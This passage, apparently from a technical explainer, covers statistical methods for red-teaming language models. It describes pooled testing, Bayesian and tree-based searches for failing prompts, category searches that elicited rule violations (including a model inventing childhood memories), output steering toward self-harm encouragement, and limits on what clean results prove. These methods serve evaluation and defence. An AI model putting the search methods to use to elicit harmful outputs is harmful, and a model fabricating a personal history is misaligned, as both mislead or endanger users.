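The tester now knows that prompt 1 fails without having tested it, because it belongs to both remaining sets. Testing prompt 2 shows which of those sets is correct. If prompt 4 had failed, one test would have been enough, so the average is 1.5 tests for five prompts. The entropy is 1.49 bits, compared with 4.64 bits if the five prompts had the same individual chances of failing but were independent.

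Entropy gives a lower bound on the average number of tests, but the true minimum is sometimes much higher. If all but one of 1,000 prompts fail, the entropy is only about ten bits, but any pool of two or more prompts tests positive. The tester therefore has to test prompts individually to find the harmless one.

Red teams rarely have a full list of possible failing sets, but they can measure which prompts resemble each other. *Graph-Aware Group Testing with Locally Clustered Infections* (Li, Chai and Zhang, 2026) assumes only a known network of contacts along which an infection spreads from a few sources. The infected people must then form a few connected clusters, which rules out most sets of the same size and reduces the number of tests needed.

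The simplest network is a line. If a tester could sort the 10,000 prompts along it so that the ten failing ones were next to each other, there would be only 9,991 possible failing sets, and the counting bound would fall from 112 pooled tests to 14.

When each test covers a single prompt, knowing that failures cluster helps much more with finding all of them than with finding the first. Testing every tenth prompt is sure to hit the cluster of ten and takes about 500 tests on average, compared with 909 to find the first of ten scattered failures in a random order. No order can do much better than 500, because each test rules out at most ten positions for the cluster. Once the tester has found one failure, at most nine tests on its neighbours reveal the others, so finding all ten takes about 510 tests instead of 9,092.

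### Spreading the tests out

Testing every tenth prompt is an example of an old idea in software engineering called adaptive random testing, which assumes that failures occupy connected regions and spreads tests out to hit those regions sooner. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, applied it to prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with blanks for a user's input. Their method repeats these steps:

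1. Draw some untested inputs at random as candidates.
2. For each candidate, measure the distance to the nearest input already tested.
3. Test the candidate for which that distance is largest.

They tried this on 46 tasks with known answers, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles, using two OpenAI models. A score of 100 would mean finding the failures as early as possible, and random order scores about 50. The best distance measure compresses two texts together and checks how much space their shared content saves. It beat random order by an average of 3.6 points, or about 7%.

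Results on individual tasks varied widely around the average. The compression distance gained 34 points on a task about following directions and lost 14 on a logic puzzle, and it did worse than random on 17 of the 46 tasks. A distance based on sentence meaning scored 26 on an object-counting task, far below random. Spreading tests out by the wrong kind of similarity can therefore work worse than choosing them at random.

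Yoon and colleagues also tried measuring distance only from inputs that had passed, so that the method would no longer steer away from known failures. This raised the compression method's score by only about 1% on average. The change stops the tester from avoiding a failure's neighbours but doesn't make the tester seek them out, and the line example suggests that most of the gain should come from seeking them out.

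### Following the failures already found

The Bayesian red teaming of Lee and colleagues, published in 2023, does seek them out. It starts with a fixed list of inputs and converts each one into a string of numbers that represents its meaning. The basic version then works as follows:

1. Send a random sample of inputs to the target model, and have a classifier score each output from −1 to 1. A score above zero counts as a failure.
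2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts a score for every untested input from the scores of similar inputs, and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. For each untested input, calculate the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which its score would beat a reference value. An input can rank highly because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain.
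4. Subtract a penalty for inputs worded like failures already found.
5. Test a varied batch of the highest-ranking inputs, add the results and return to step 2.

A second version also replaces words in the listed inputs, so it can find failures that are not on the list. The table shows the percentage of 20,000 queries that produced a failure in BlenderBot-3B, an early chatbot. The "ranked" column comes from a simpler method that sent the inputs the classifier rated most offensive, without learning from the results.

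| Source of the inputs | Random | Ranked | Bayesian | Bayesian, using the ranking scores | Bayesian, with word changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by the Bloom model | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 39.1 |
| Written by the OPT-66B model | 4.2 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 52.5 | 70.8 |
| ConvAI2 conversations | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 44.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 41.3 |
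| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 57.2 | 50.2 | 57.5 | 65.2 |

On the first list, the basic method found about 2,060 failures, compared with 160 for random choice. Where failures were already common, as in the last row, it found only twice as many as random choice.

The OPT-66B row shows how much unequal prior chances of failure can matter. A fixed ranking found nearly four times as many failures as the method that learned from results but ignored the ranking scores. Using both the scores and the results worked best. Ranking requires running the classifier on every input, but no extra queries to the target model.

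At a prevalence of 0.8%, the basic Bayesian method took 9.7 ordinary queries to find each failure, surprisingly close to the roughly 8.5 tests that splitting would take with ideal pooled tests. It came this close because it exploits clustering among failures, which standard splitting ignores. However, the Bayesian method finds failing prompts that resemble other failures, whereas splitting finds them wherever they are.

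Some of the 2,060 may not be real failures, since Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier can raise false alarms. The search uses the classifier's scores to choose its next queries, so if the classifier always flags harmless answers about one subject, the search will send more queries about that subject. A random sample would include such errors only in proportion to how common they are.

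### Dividing the budget between new topics and old ones

A search needs a rule for when to stop exploiting a known weakness and look elsewhere. In PROBELLM, Huang and colleagues organise earlier test questions into two trees. One tree grows by adding questions on new topics, and the other by varying questions already asked, for example by swapping names or quantities. For each question, PROBELLM records how many follow-up questions came from it and how many of those the target model got wrong.

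To choose where to go next, the program calculates for each branch

failure rate so far + β × √(ln N / m),

where N is the number of visits to the parent question, m is the number of visits to the branch, and β sets the weight given to exploration. It then takes the branch with the highest total.

Suppose β is 1 and the parent has had 20 visits. Branch A has produced five failures in ten visits, so its total is 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05. Branch B has produced none, but because it has had only two visits, its total is 0 + 1.22 = 1.22, and the program tries B. If that test also finds no failure, B's total falls to 1.01 and the program returns to A.

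For a new topic, the program groups earlier questions by meaning, picks a typical question from each group and asks a language model to write something different from all of them. The model can search the web and run code to check the reference answer.

Huang and colleagues compared PROBELLM with two earlier methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, using the same question writer and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the target. Across five subject areas, the target answered 71–90% of PROBELLM's questions wrongly, compared with 38–67% for AutoDetect and 35–46% for PAIR. Each test case cost less than ten cents on average. The failures PROBELLM found also formed clearer patterns, as a clustering program left 37% of them ungrouped, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR.

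These were factual and reasoning questions with checkable answers, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often models break safety rules. Pooling saves no tests in the worst case once the share of inputs that fail passes a threshold somewhere between 33% and 37%, and nearly every model in this study failed more often than that on nearly every subject. A tester who can write inputs that fail most of the time therefore has no reason to pool them.

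### Searching for categories of queries

Rahn and colleagues search for descriptions of queries instead of individual queries. One such description is a request in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival. Claude Sonnet 4 often responded to these requests with memories of its own childhood in China, which broke a rule against claiming a life history.

In their system, a category generator proposes category descriptions, and a query generator writes realistic queries that fit them. Both learned from 1.4 million public user queries. A reward model scores how badly each response breaks the rule, and a category's score is the average over 16 queries.

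They refine the categories in two ways. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator to propose descriptions that score highly. The second, called query-category iteration, doesn't retrain any model during the search:

1. Keep the five highest-scoring queries found so far, with their responses.
2. Ask a strong language model to list the features that the five queries share.
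3. Write new queries using different subsets of those features, along with some queries from random categories.
4. Test the new queries, keep the best five overall and repeat.

Testing subsets of the features helps separate those that cause the violations from those that only appear alongside them, much as delta debugging does for the parts of one prompt.

The researchers gave both methods and a random search 102,400 queries each, enough to score 6,400 random categories. The table shows the score of the best category each method found, averaged over three runs. Higher scores mean worse violations, and scores can be compared only within the same rule.

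| Rule against | Target model | Random search | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advocating AI supremacy | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Advocating AI supremacy | GPT-4.1-Mini | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Supporting illegal activity | Llama-3.1-8B | −2.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Supporting illegal activity | GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Religious discrimination | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
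| Religious discrimination | GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Both methods beat random search in every setting. Rahn and colleagues add in Anthropic's March 2026 summary of the work that query-category iteration tends to improve faster, especially when the query budget is small. The table doesn't show how many more violations a tester would find, because the scores are not failure rates.

In this comparison, the categories could include queries that openly asked for bad behaviour, and many of the results looked like deliberate attempts to break the model. To find more surprising failures, such as the Spring Festival essays, the researchers added a filter that gave the lowest possible score to queries that asked too directly for a violation.

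### Why a category is not a pool

Suppose a category contains 1,000 prompts, one of which always fails. A true pooled test of all 1,000 is certain to be positive. A query drawn at random from the category tests only one prompt, so it has a one in 1,000 chance of being positive.

The next table shows how the comparison changes as more of the prompts fail, assuming correct verdicts.

| Failing prompts among 1,000 | Pooled test is positive | One random query is positive | At least one of 16 is positive |
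| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 1% | 15% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 81% |
| 300 | 100% | 30% | 99.7% |

A negative pooled test clears all 1,000 prompts in the pool, while 16 clean queries clear only 16. If each of the ten failing prompts in the running example came from a different category, sampling from categories would find failures no faster than testing random prompts. Sampling works well only when a large share of a category fails, and the search is meant to find such categories.

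Averaging the scores also makes a single failure easy to miss, since one terrible response among 16 barely changes the category's score. Rahn and colleagues instead trained their category generator on the highest score in each category, and found that this led to better average scores too.

Categories do have one advantage over pools, because a pooled test gives information only about the prompts in it. If a third of the sampled queries in a category fail, similar queries that nobody has written yet will probably fail about as often, and a developer can use the category's description to write training examples.

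### Better inputs or more samples?

The methods so far change the input. If the same input causes a failure in only some responses, the tester can also change how the target model's responses are sampled. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) compared the two approaches using equal computing time.

They built on BLOOM, an auditing program that takes a description of an unwanted behaviour, writes scenarios in which the behaviour might occur, plays the user in short conversations and has a judge rate the results. Their input-side addition lets the program revise its conversational strategy based on earlier ratings. Their output-side addition steers the target model towards responses that show the behaviour but are about as probable under the unmodified model as ordinary samples.

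For encouragement of self-harm by a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the average ratings, as a percentage of the maximum, were:

| Method | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Several ordinary attempts per scenario, keeping the worst response | 51% |
| Two word-by-word searches for better inputs | 32% and 34% |
| Revising the strategy between attempts | 66% |
| Steering the responses | 99.5% |
| Revising and steering | 100% |

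The word-by-word searches did worse than making more attempts, because they used the computing time to refine each message. Revising the strategy helped, but much less than steering did. Across four small models and eight behaviours, revising and steering together beat repeated ordinary attempts in 30 of 32 settings.

Steering needs access to the target model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also makes failures look more common than they are. Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary responses it took to match the rating of one steered response. The count ranged from 11 to 898 across six settings, with a median of 48.5. The ratings didn't predict these counts well. Steering raised the rating by 48 points in one setting and 44 in another, but matching the steered rating took 63 ordinary responses in the first and 898 in the second.

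The judge's ratings also determined which responses the researchers kept, so its mistakes could have inflated the results. When a different model rated the same conversations, steering still led the methods without steering by about 40 points.

### Isolated, repeated and very rare failures

A model that predicts failures from similar inputs gives a low score to a failing prompt whose neighbours all pass. Suppose nine of the ten failing prompts in the running example form a cluster and the tenth is unlike the other nine. A guided search might find the nine within a few hundred tests. Testing the remaining prompts in random order would take nearly 5,000 more tests on average to find the tenth, and following the predictions could take even longer. If true pooled tests were available, repeated halving would find it in 14.

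Failures may be isolated more often than a similarity measure suggests. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings can change a request's failure probability by orders of magnitude, so two prompts with nearly the same meaning can behave very differently. A tester can guard against this by spending part of the budget on prompts chosen at random, regardless of the predictions.

The opposite problem is finding the same failure repeatedly. Rahn and colleagues noticed that queries became more alike late in their reinforcement-learning runs. In PROBELLM, searching more deeply raised the failure rate in four of five subject areas. In the fifth, the rate fell slightly at the greatest depth, which Huang and colleagues attribute to redundant questions. Lee and colleagues address repetition directly by penalizing similar wording, and their basic method found failures at least as varied as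 those from random choice. But the penalty compares words, so two differently worded prompts that fail for the same reason could still count as separate discoveries.

Some repetition is useful because a single error could be a fluke, but several similar ones reveal a pattern that a developer can fix. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model that mistook descriptions of companies for descriptions of buildings because the text mentioned locations.

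A search can also succeed by finding queries that users almost never send. Reinforcement learning produced some categories with ten or more features, which reliably caused violations but described very specific queries. Suppose each feature applies to one query in five, independently of the others. A category with ten features then covers about one query in 10 million, while one with three features covers one in 125. If users send a million queries a day, a violation rate of 50% in the narrow category produces one violation about every 20 days, while a rate of 1% in the broad category produces 80 a day. Features of real queries often occur together, so the true gap would probably be smaller, but a search that ranks categories only by violation rate would still put the narrow one first.

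## How should a fixed query budget be spent, and what can be claimed when it runs out?

Suppose a red team has 6,000 target queries, 3,500 judge calls and 250 human readings for the 10,000 prompts in the running example. It would find four or five of the ten failing prompts on average if it judged most outputs in batches of eight, but two or three if it judged every output alone, because it would run out of judge calls sooner. If the prompts it picked at random produced no failures, it could also claim with 95% confidence that at most about 0.14% of the 10,000 prompts fail.

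The budgets are invented, and the plan is an original calculation, not a published protocol. It assumes that a failing prompt always fails and that the judge, reading outputs one at a time, catches 90% of failures and flags 1% of harmless outputs.

### A plan with three budgets

1. Fix the aim and the rule. The team writes down what counts as a violation, what it wants to find and when it will stop. It also draws 2,500 prompts at random, before it has seen any results.
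2. Run a pilot on 1,000 of those random prompts, judging each output alone. A person reads the flagged outputs, of which there are about 11, including ten false alarms.
3. Plant known failing outputs in batches of different sizes to see how many the judge still catches.
4. Choose a batch size, or decide to keep judging outputs one at a time.
5. Test the other 1,500 random prompts, then spend 3,000 queries on a guided search and 500 on repeats.
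6. Have a person confirm each prompt that the judge flags.
7. Stop when the plan is complete or a budget runs out, and report the random sample separately from the search.

The table shows the average cost of each step if the team chooses batches of eight.

| Step | Target queries | Judge calls | Human readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pilot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11 |
| 100 planted failures, alone and in three batch sizes | 0 | 400 | 100 |
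| Batches of harmless outputs | 0 | 220 | 0 |
| Rest of the random sample | 1,500 | 310 | Up to 16 |
| Guided search | 3,000 | 630 | Up to 32 |
| Repeats | 500 | 500 | 15 |
| Reserve | 0 | 440 | 76 |
| Total | 6,000 | 3,500 | 250 |

The reserve is needed because the number of calls that batching needs varies. Chance alone typically changes the total by about 50 calls, and a search that targets suspicious prompts will produce more flagged batches than a random sample does. If the random prompts are tested first, an overrun shortens the search but doesn't affect the prevalence estimate.

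### Planting known failures

The pilot will contain about one failing prompt, too few to measure how many failures the judge misses. Haber, Malinovsky and Albert (2020), in *Is Group Testing Ready for Prime-Time in Disease Identification?*, calculated how many naturally occurring cases it would take to measure this for pooled medical tests. One of their scenarios required 31,679 people and 92,789 tests at a prevalence of 5%, and failing prompts in the running example are fifty times rarer than that.

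A red team can avoid this problem by planting failures. It collects 100 outputs that break the rule, from earlier rounds or from a less safe model, and a person confirms each one. The judge then reads each failure alone and at a random position in one batch each of 8, 16 and 32 otherwise harmless outputs, which takes 400 calls. The team also sorts the pilot's harmless outputs into batches of the same three sizes to measure how often the judge wrongly flags a harmless batch, which takes about 220 calls.

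If all the planted failures are outputs that this judge flagged in the past, they leave out the kinds of failure it misses. The clean batches should include outputs that the judge flagged and a person cleared, because those are most likely to cause false alarms.

If the judge catches 88 of 100 planted failures in batches of eight, its true detection rate at that batch size is probably between 80% and 94%. That range is narrow enough to tell a good batch size from a bad one.

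Detection in red-teaming might fall as pools grow, as it did in virus testing. In *Dorfman pooling enhances SARS-CoV-2 large-scale community testing efficiency*, pools of four to eight samples detected 98% of the infections that individual tests found, while pools of 16 detected 84% and pools of 32 detected 82%. For weakly positive samples, detection fell much more steeply, from 92% in pools of eight to 30% in pools of 32. The red-teaming counterpart of a weakly positive sample would be a borderline violation, so the planted violations should include borderline cases as well as blatant ones.

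### How many judge calls a batch saves

Two-stage batching is Dorfman's method with a judge in place of the laboratory. Let m be the batch size, p the prevalence, S the chance that the judge flags a batch containing a failure, and F the chance that it flags a clean batch. Both S and F depend on the batch size. A batch is clean with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance that the judge flags it is

A = S × [1 − (1 − p)^m] + F × (1 − p)^m.

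Every batch takes one call, and a flagged batch takes m more. The average is therefore 1 + mA calls per batch, or

1/m + A calls per output.

Haber and colleagues use the same formula for medical tests. With batches of eight, about 0.8% of batches contain a failing output. If each harmless output independently has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, then F, the chance of flagging a harmless batch, is 7.7%. If S, the chance of flagging a batch that contains a failing output, is 88%, then A, the share of all batches flagged, is 8.4%. Testing therefore takes 0.125 + 0.084, or about 0.21, calls per output.

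The formula leaves out missed failures. A failing output must be flagged twice to be caught, so the judge catches it with probability 0.9 × S if the two verdicts err independently. Verdun, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Group Testing for SARS-CoV-2 Allows for Up to 10-Fold Efficiency Increase*, note that if both stages have the same sensitivity, the overall sensitivity is that value squared.

The next table compares three batch sizes with judging all 10,000 outputs individually. The values of S are assumptions, calculated by multiplying the virus-testing figures by the judge's 90% sensitivity. A real team would replace them with results from its own planted failures.

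| Batch size | S | Judge calls | Failures missed, out of ten | False flags for a person to read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (single judging) | – | 10,000 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 8 | 88% | 2,090 | 2.1 | 8 |
| 16 | 75% | 2,210 | 3.3 | 16 |
| 32 | 73% | 3,210 | 3.4 | 29 |

Batches of eight take about a fifth as many calls as judging one at a time and miss about one more failure. Larger batches take more calls than batches of eight and miss more failures.

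The last two columns assume that the judge's errors are independent. If an output that triggers a false alarm in a batch always triggers another when judged alone, about 100 false flags remain at every batch size. But if the judge always recognises a failure alone after catching it in a batch, batches of eight miss only 1.2 failures. The team can find out where the judge falls between these extremes by counting how many plants it catches both in a batch and alone.

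### Which inputs change the choice

The judge's false-positive rate has the largest effect on the best batch size. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, the number of calls would fall to about 1,400 for batches of eight, 900 for batches of 16 and 850 for batches of 32. The largest batches would then need the fewest calls, even though they miss a third of the failures.

Haber and colleagues warn that poor sensitivity makes pooling look more efficient, because when a pool containing a positive tests negative, no follow-up tests are run. In one of their examples, with a prevalence of 1%, the design that uses the fewest tests has pools of 12 and takes 0.18 tests per person, but misses 17% of infections. They recommend minimising the number of tests subject to a minimum sensitivity. If that minimum is 95%, the best design in the example is to test everyone individually. A red team that required catching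 at least three-quarters of failures would choose batches of eight from the table, even with the better judge.

Whether batching or single judging finds more failures also depends on the judging budget. In the plan, the pilot, the repeats and checking the plants one at a time take 1,600 calls. Single judging would use the remaining 1,900 calls on new prompts, at one output per call, while batching covers all 4,500 outputs. Batching therefore finds more failures unless the judge catches fewer than about 42% of the plants in batches of eight. But with more than about 5,600 judge calls, single judging would find more, because it misses fewer failures in the outputs it reads.

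Prevalence affects the number of calls much less. If ten times as many prompts failed, judging the whole list in batches of eight would take about 2,640 calls instead of 2,090. The team can therefore choose a batch size without knowing exactly how common failures are.

### Search, repeats and confirmation

The random sample finds about two failing prompts on average. The guided search would add between two and three even if it did no better than random choice, and more if failures cluster. The team should mix outputs on different subjects in each batch, because the questions that interfered with each other in Delaunay's experiments were related.

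The 500 repeats are meant to detect prompts that fail only some of the time. They will find nothing new if every failing prompt always fails, as the plan assumes. The team could send each of five confirmed prompts 20 more times to estimate how often it fails. It could spend the other 400 queries on 40 prompts that passed once but closely resemble a confirmed failure, trying each ten times. Ten tries give a 65% chance of catching a prompt that fails 10% of the time.

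Instead of having a person confirm the flags, a team could correct the flagged share mathematically. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, measure a judge's error rates on human-labelled examples and then apply a standard correction from medical screening. In the terms used here, it is

estimated prevalence = (share flagged − φ) / (sensitivity − φ),

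where φ is the judge's false-positive rate.

If the judge flags 11 of the 1,000 pilot outputs, the estimate is 0.11%, close to the truth. If it flags 15, the estimate is 0.56%, and if it flags eight, the estimate is below zero. The typical error is 0.37 percentage points, nearly four times the true prevalence, even if the team knows both error rates exactly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor at telling good outputs from bad ones, because its denominator is then small. The method is more useful when failures are common. When they are rare, a person can remove most of the uncertainty caused by false flags by reading the 11 flagged outputs.

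If a search produces more flags than people can read, the team can check a sample from each category of failure, much as *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates false positives from an expert audit of a stratified sample. The team should report unread flags as unconfirmed.

### What an empty result supports

Each random query has a chance sp of producing a confirmed failure, where p is the prevalence and s is the share of failures that the judging process catches. By the earlier rule for repeated sampling, about 3/(sp) queries give a 95% chance of at least one. If N queries produce none, the 95% upper limit on p is therefore about

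3/(sN).

If a perfect judge finds no failures in N prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/N, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. If the judge finds no failures in the pilot of 1,000 prompts, the limit is 0.3% for a perfect judge and 0.33% for one that catches 90% of failures.

In the full random sample, the pilot counts as 900 perfectly judged prompts. The other 1,500 are judged in batches of eight, which catch 79% of failures, so they count as about 1,190. This makes the sample equivalent to about 2,090 perfectly judged prompts. If it contains no confirmed failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.14%, or about 14 failing prompts on the list. With one confirmed failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the limit rises to 0.23%. With two, the 3 becomes 6.3 and the limit rises to 0.30%.

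An upper limit of 14 failing prompts is consistent with a true count of ten. In the running example, about one team in ten would find no failures in its random sample even though ten prompts on the list fail.

The formula leaves out false positives because a person checks every flag. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024), surveys meant to show that a region is free of a cattle disease usually treat false positives as impossible for the same reason. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method by Cameron and Baldock for cases where nobody can check every positive. The method sets a cutoff for the number of positives. If the count is at or below the cutoff, an investigator can still claim that the prevalence is under a chosen level.

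The limit 3/(sN) also holds if a team checks the results after every query and stops while it has still found no failures, with N as the number of queries so far. For any true prevalence, the limit is wrong only if the team goes more than a certain number of queries without finding a failure, and the chance of that is 5% however often the team checks. But a team that finds a failure, fixes it and leaves it out of the count cannot use the formula for the original model.

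The estimate of s deserves the most suspicion. If real failures are half as likely to be caught as the planted ones, the limit doubles to 0.29%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects before taking "none observed" as evidence of safety.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts fail. If the plan's random sample finds no failures, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 2.8, which lowers its probability from 50% to 26%. The same result would be far stronger evidence against a rate of 1%, because a clean sample would be very unlikely at that rate. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of a few hundred prompts can give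 useful evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones.

All these limits apply only to the list. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Even a very low failure rate on such a list is weak evidence about ordinary use unless there is some other reason to expect similar results in both.

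A related problem is that rewordings can reduce the effective sample size. If the list consists of families of ten similar prompts, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1.9. A sample of 1,000 then counts as about 530 when the team generalises to new families. If the team draws each prompt at random, claims about the list itself don't need the correction, because the sample represents the list however many near-copies the list contains.

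### Why a negative batch or a failed search proves less

In the theorems, a negative pool clears every item in it. With a real judge, this holds only if batching hides no failures and the judge misses none. Otherwise, a pass only makes a failure less likely. A batch of eight has a 0.8% chance of containing a failing output before judging and about a 0.1% chance after the judge passes it. For a batch of 32, the chance falls only from 3.2% to 1.2%. The team should therefore record prompts in a passed batch as "passed in a batch", and can return to them if it later finds failures nearby.

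The guided search can't support a prevalence estimate, because it favours prompts that look likely to fail. Finding no failures is equally hard to interpret, since the search may have favoured the wrong prompts. The only direct claim about prevalence is that the list contains at least as many failing prompts as the team has confirmed.

Kaur suggests counting a whole adaptive campaign as a single trial, even if the tester sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how often the same procedure succeeds against unsafe models and against acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, these rates are 90% and 10%, and one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the procedure instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5.

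To measure the first of these rates, a team needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault. Planted failures are not enough, because they test whether the judge recognises a failure and not whether the search can produce one. The second rate is harder to measure because it requires models already known to be acceptable.

### Estimating a rate from deliberately chosen prompts

In active testing, the tester chooses informative examples and then weights the results to correct for that choice. If a suspicious prompt is picked ten times as often as it would be in a random draw, its result counts a tenth as much. The correction works only if every prompt has some chance of being picked and the tester knows that chance, so it doesn't work for a search that always tests the highest-ranked prompts.

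Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used this approach to estimate how well language models classify text. A second model, sometimes much smaller than the target, learned from a few labelled examples at the start and then predicted, without further training, which examples would be most informative. The error of the estimates was typically 25–50% lower than with random sampling, with a median reduction of 32%.

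The researchers' method for estimating the error from a single run gave approximate 95% intervals that contained the true error only 88% of the time. Active testing also did badly in one setting, which they traced to many wrong labels in the dataset. A red team whose judge makes persistent errors could have the same problem.

Errors were much more common in these tasks than in the running example. When failures are rare, a good hint helps a tester find them much more than it helps estimate how many there are. Suppose a team with 1,000 queries has the earlier hint that 500 prompts on a sensitive subject contain eight of the ten failures. If it tests all 500 and then 500 random prompts from the rest of the list, it finds about eight failures, compared with about one from testing 1,000 random prompts. But the typical error in its estimate of the total falls only from 9.5 prompts to six, because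 it has tested only 500 of the other 9,500.

A tester may also want to stop as soon as an estimate is precise enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the number of queries doesn't depend on the results. A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after each query, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value, so it stays valid whenever the tester stops.

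*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines confidence sequences with adaptive choice of questions. The method needs a fixed list of questions and records of how earlier models answered them, and it assumes that the new model's results on different questions are independent. Poor predictions from the old records widen the confidence intervals but don't invalidate them.

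In simulations with 500 questions, no rule for choosing questions was best in every setting, and picking them at random often did as well as the adaptive rules. The narrowest target range was five percentage points wide, fifty times the prevalence in the running example. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, had reported large savings in queries from a similar use of old records, but their guarantee is approximate and doesn't cover a tester who uses the results to decide when to stop.

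### Betting against a model

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* tests whether a system performs below a chosen threshold on any sizeable group of inputs, rather than estimating its average performance. The tester can pick groups on hunches, change groups at any time and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose a developer claims that the model passes at least 90% of the time on every group. The tester starts with one unit of money, picks a group and tests a random input from it. If the model fails, the tester's money triples. If it passes, the money shrinks to 7/9 of what it was. When the true pass rate is exactly 90%, the average result of a bet is

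0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1,

so the tester gains nothing on average, and a higher pass rate means an average loss. If the developer is right, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is therefore at most one in 20, whatever the tester's strategy. A tester who sees three failures and one pass has 27 × 7/9 = 21 units, and can reject the claim after four queries.

In simulations based on science questions, a tester who already knew the weak group needed only 15–25 observations to reject the claim. Testers who had to find the group needed more, but adaptive ones did much better than those who followed a fixed plan. In an audit of a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes, the system's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive tester learned to concentrate on the weak categories without knowing in advance which they were.

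Showing that a model passes is harder. The tester must set an audit budget in advance, and the paper proves that until this budget is spent, no valid test can be more likely to pass a sound model than to pass a faulty one by mistake. Even after it is spent, a pass means only that this tester's strategy didn't find a weak group. In the simulations, testers with fixed plans often passed models that had a weak group.

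The method suits weaknesses that affect many inputs, and the experiments covered only groups containing at least 5% of all inputs. In the running example, that means at least 500 prompts. Even if a group of 500 contained all ten failing prompts, the model would still pass 98% of that group, so the tester could never disprove a claim of 90%. Disproving a claim of 99% would take about 770 bets on average, even for a tester who knew which group to bet against, so it would be easier to test all 500 prompts once.
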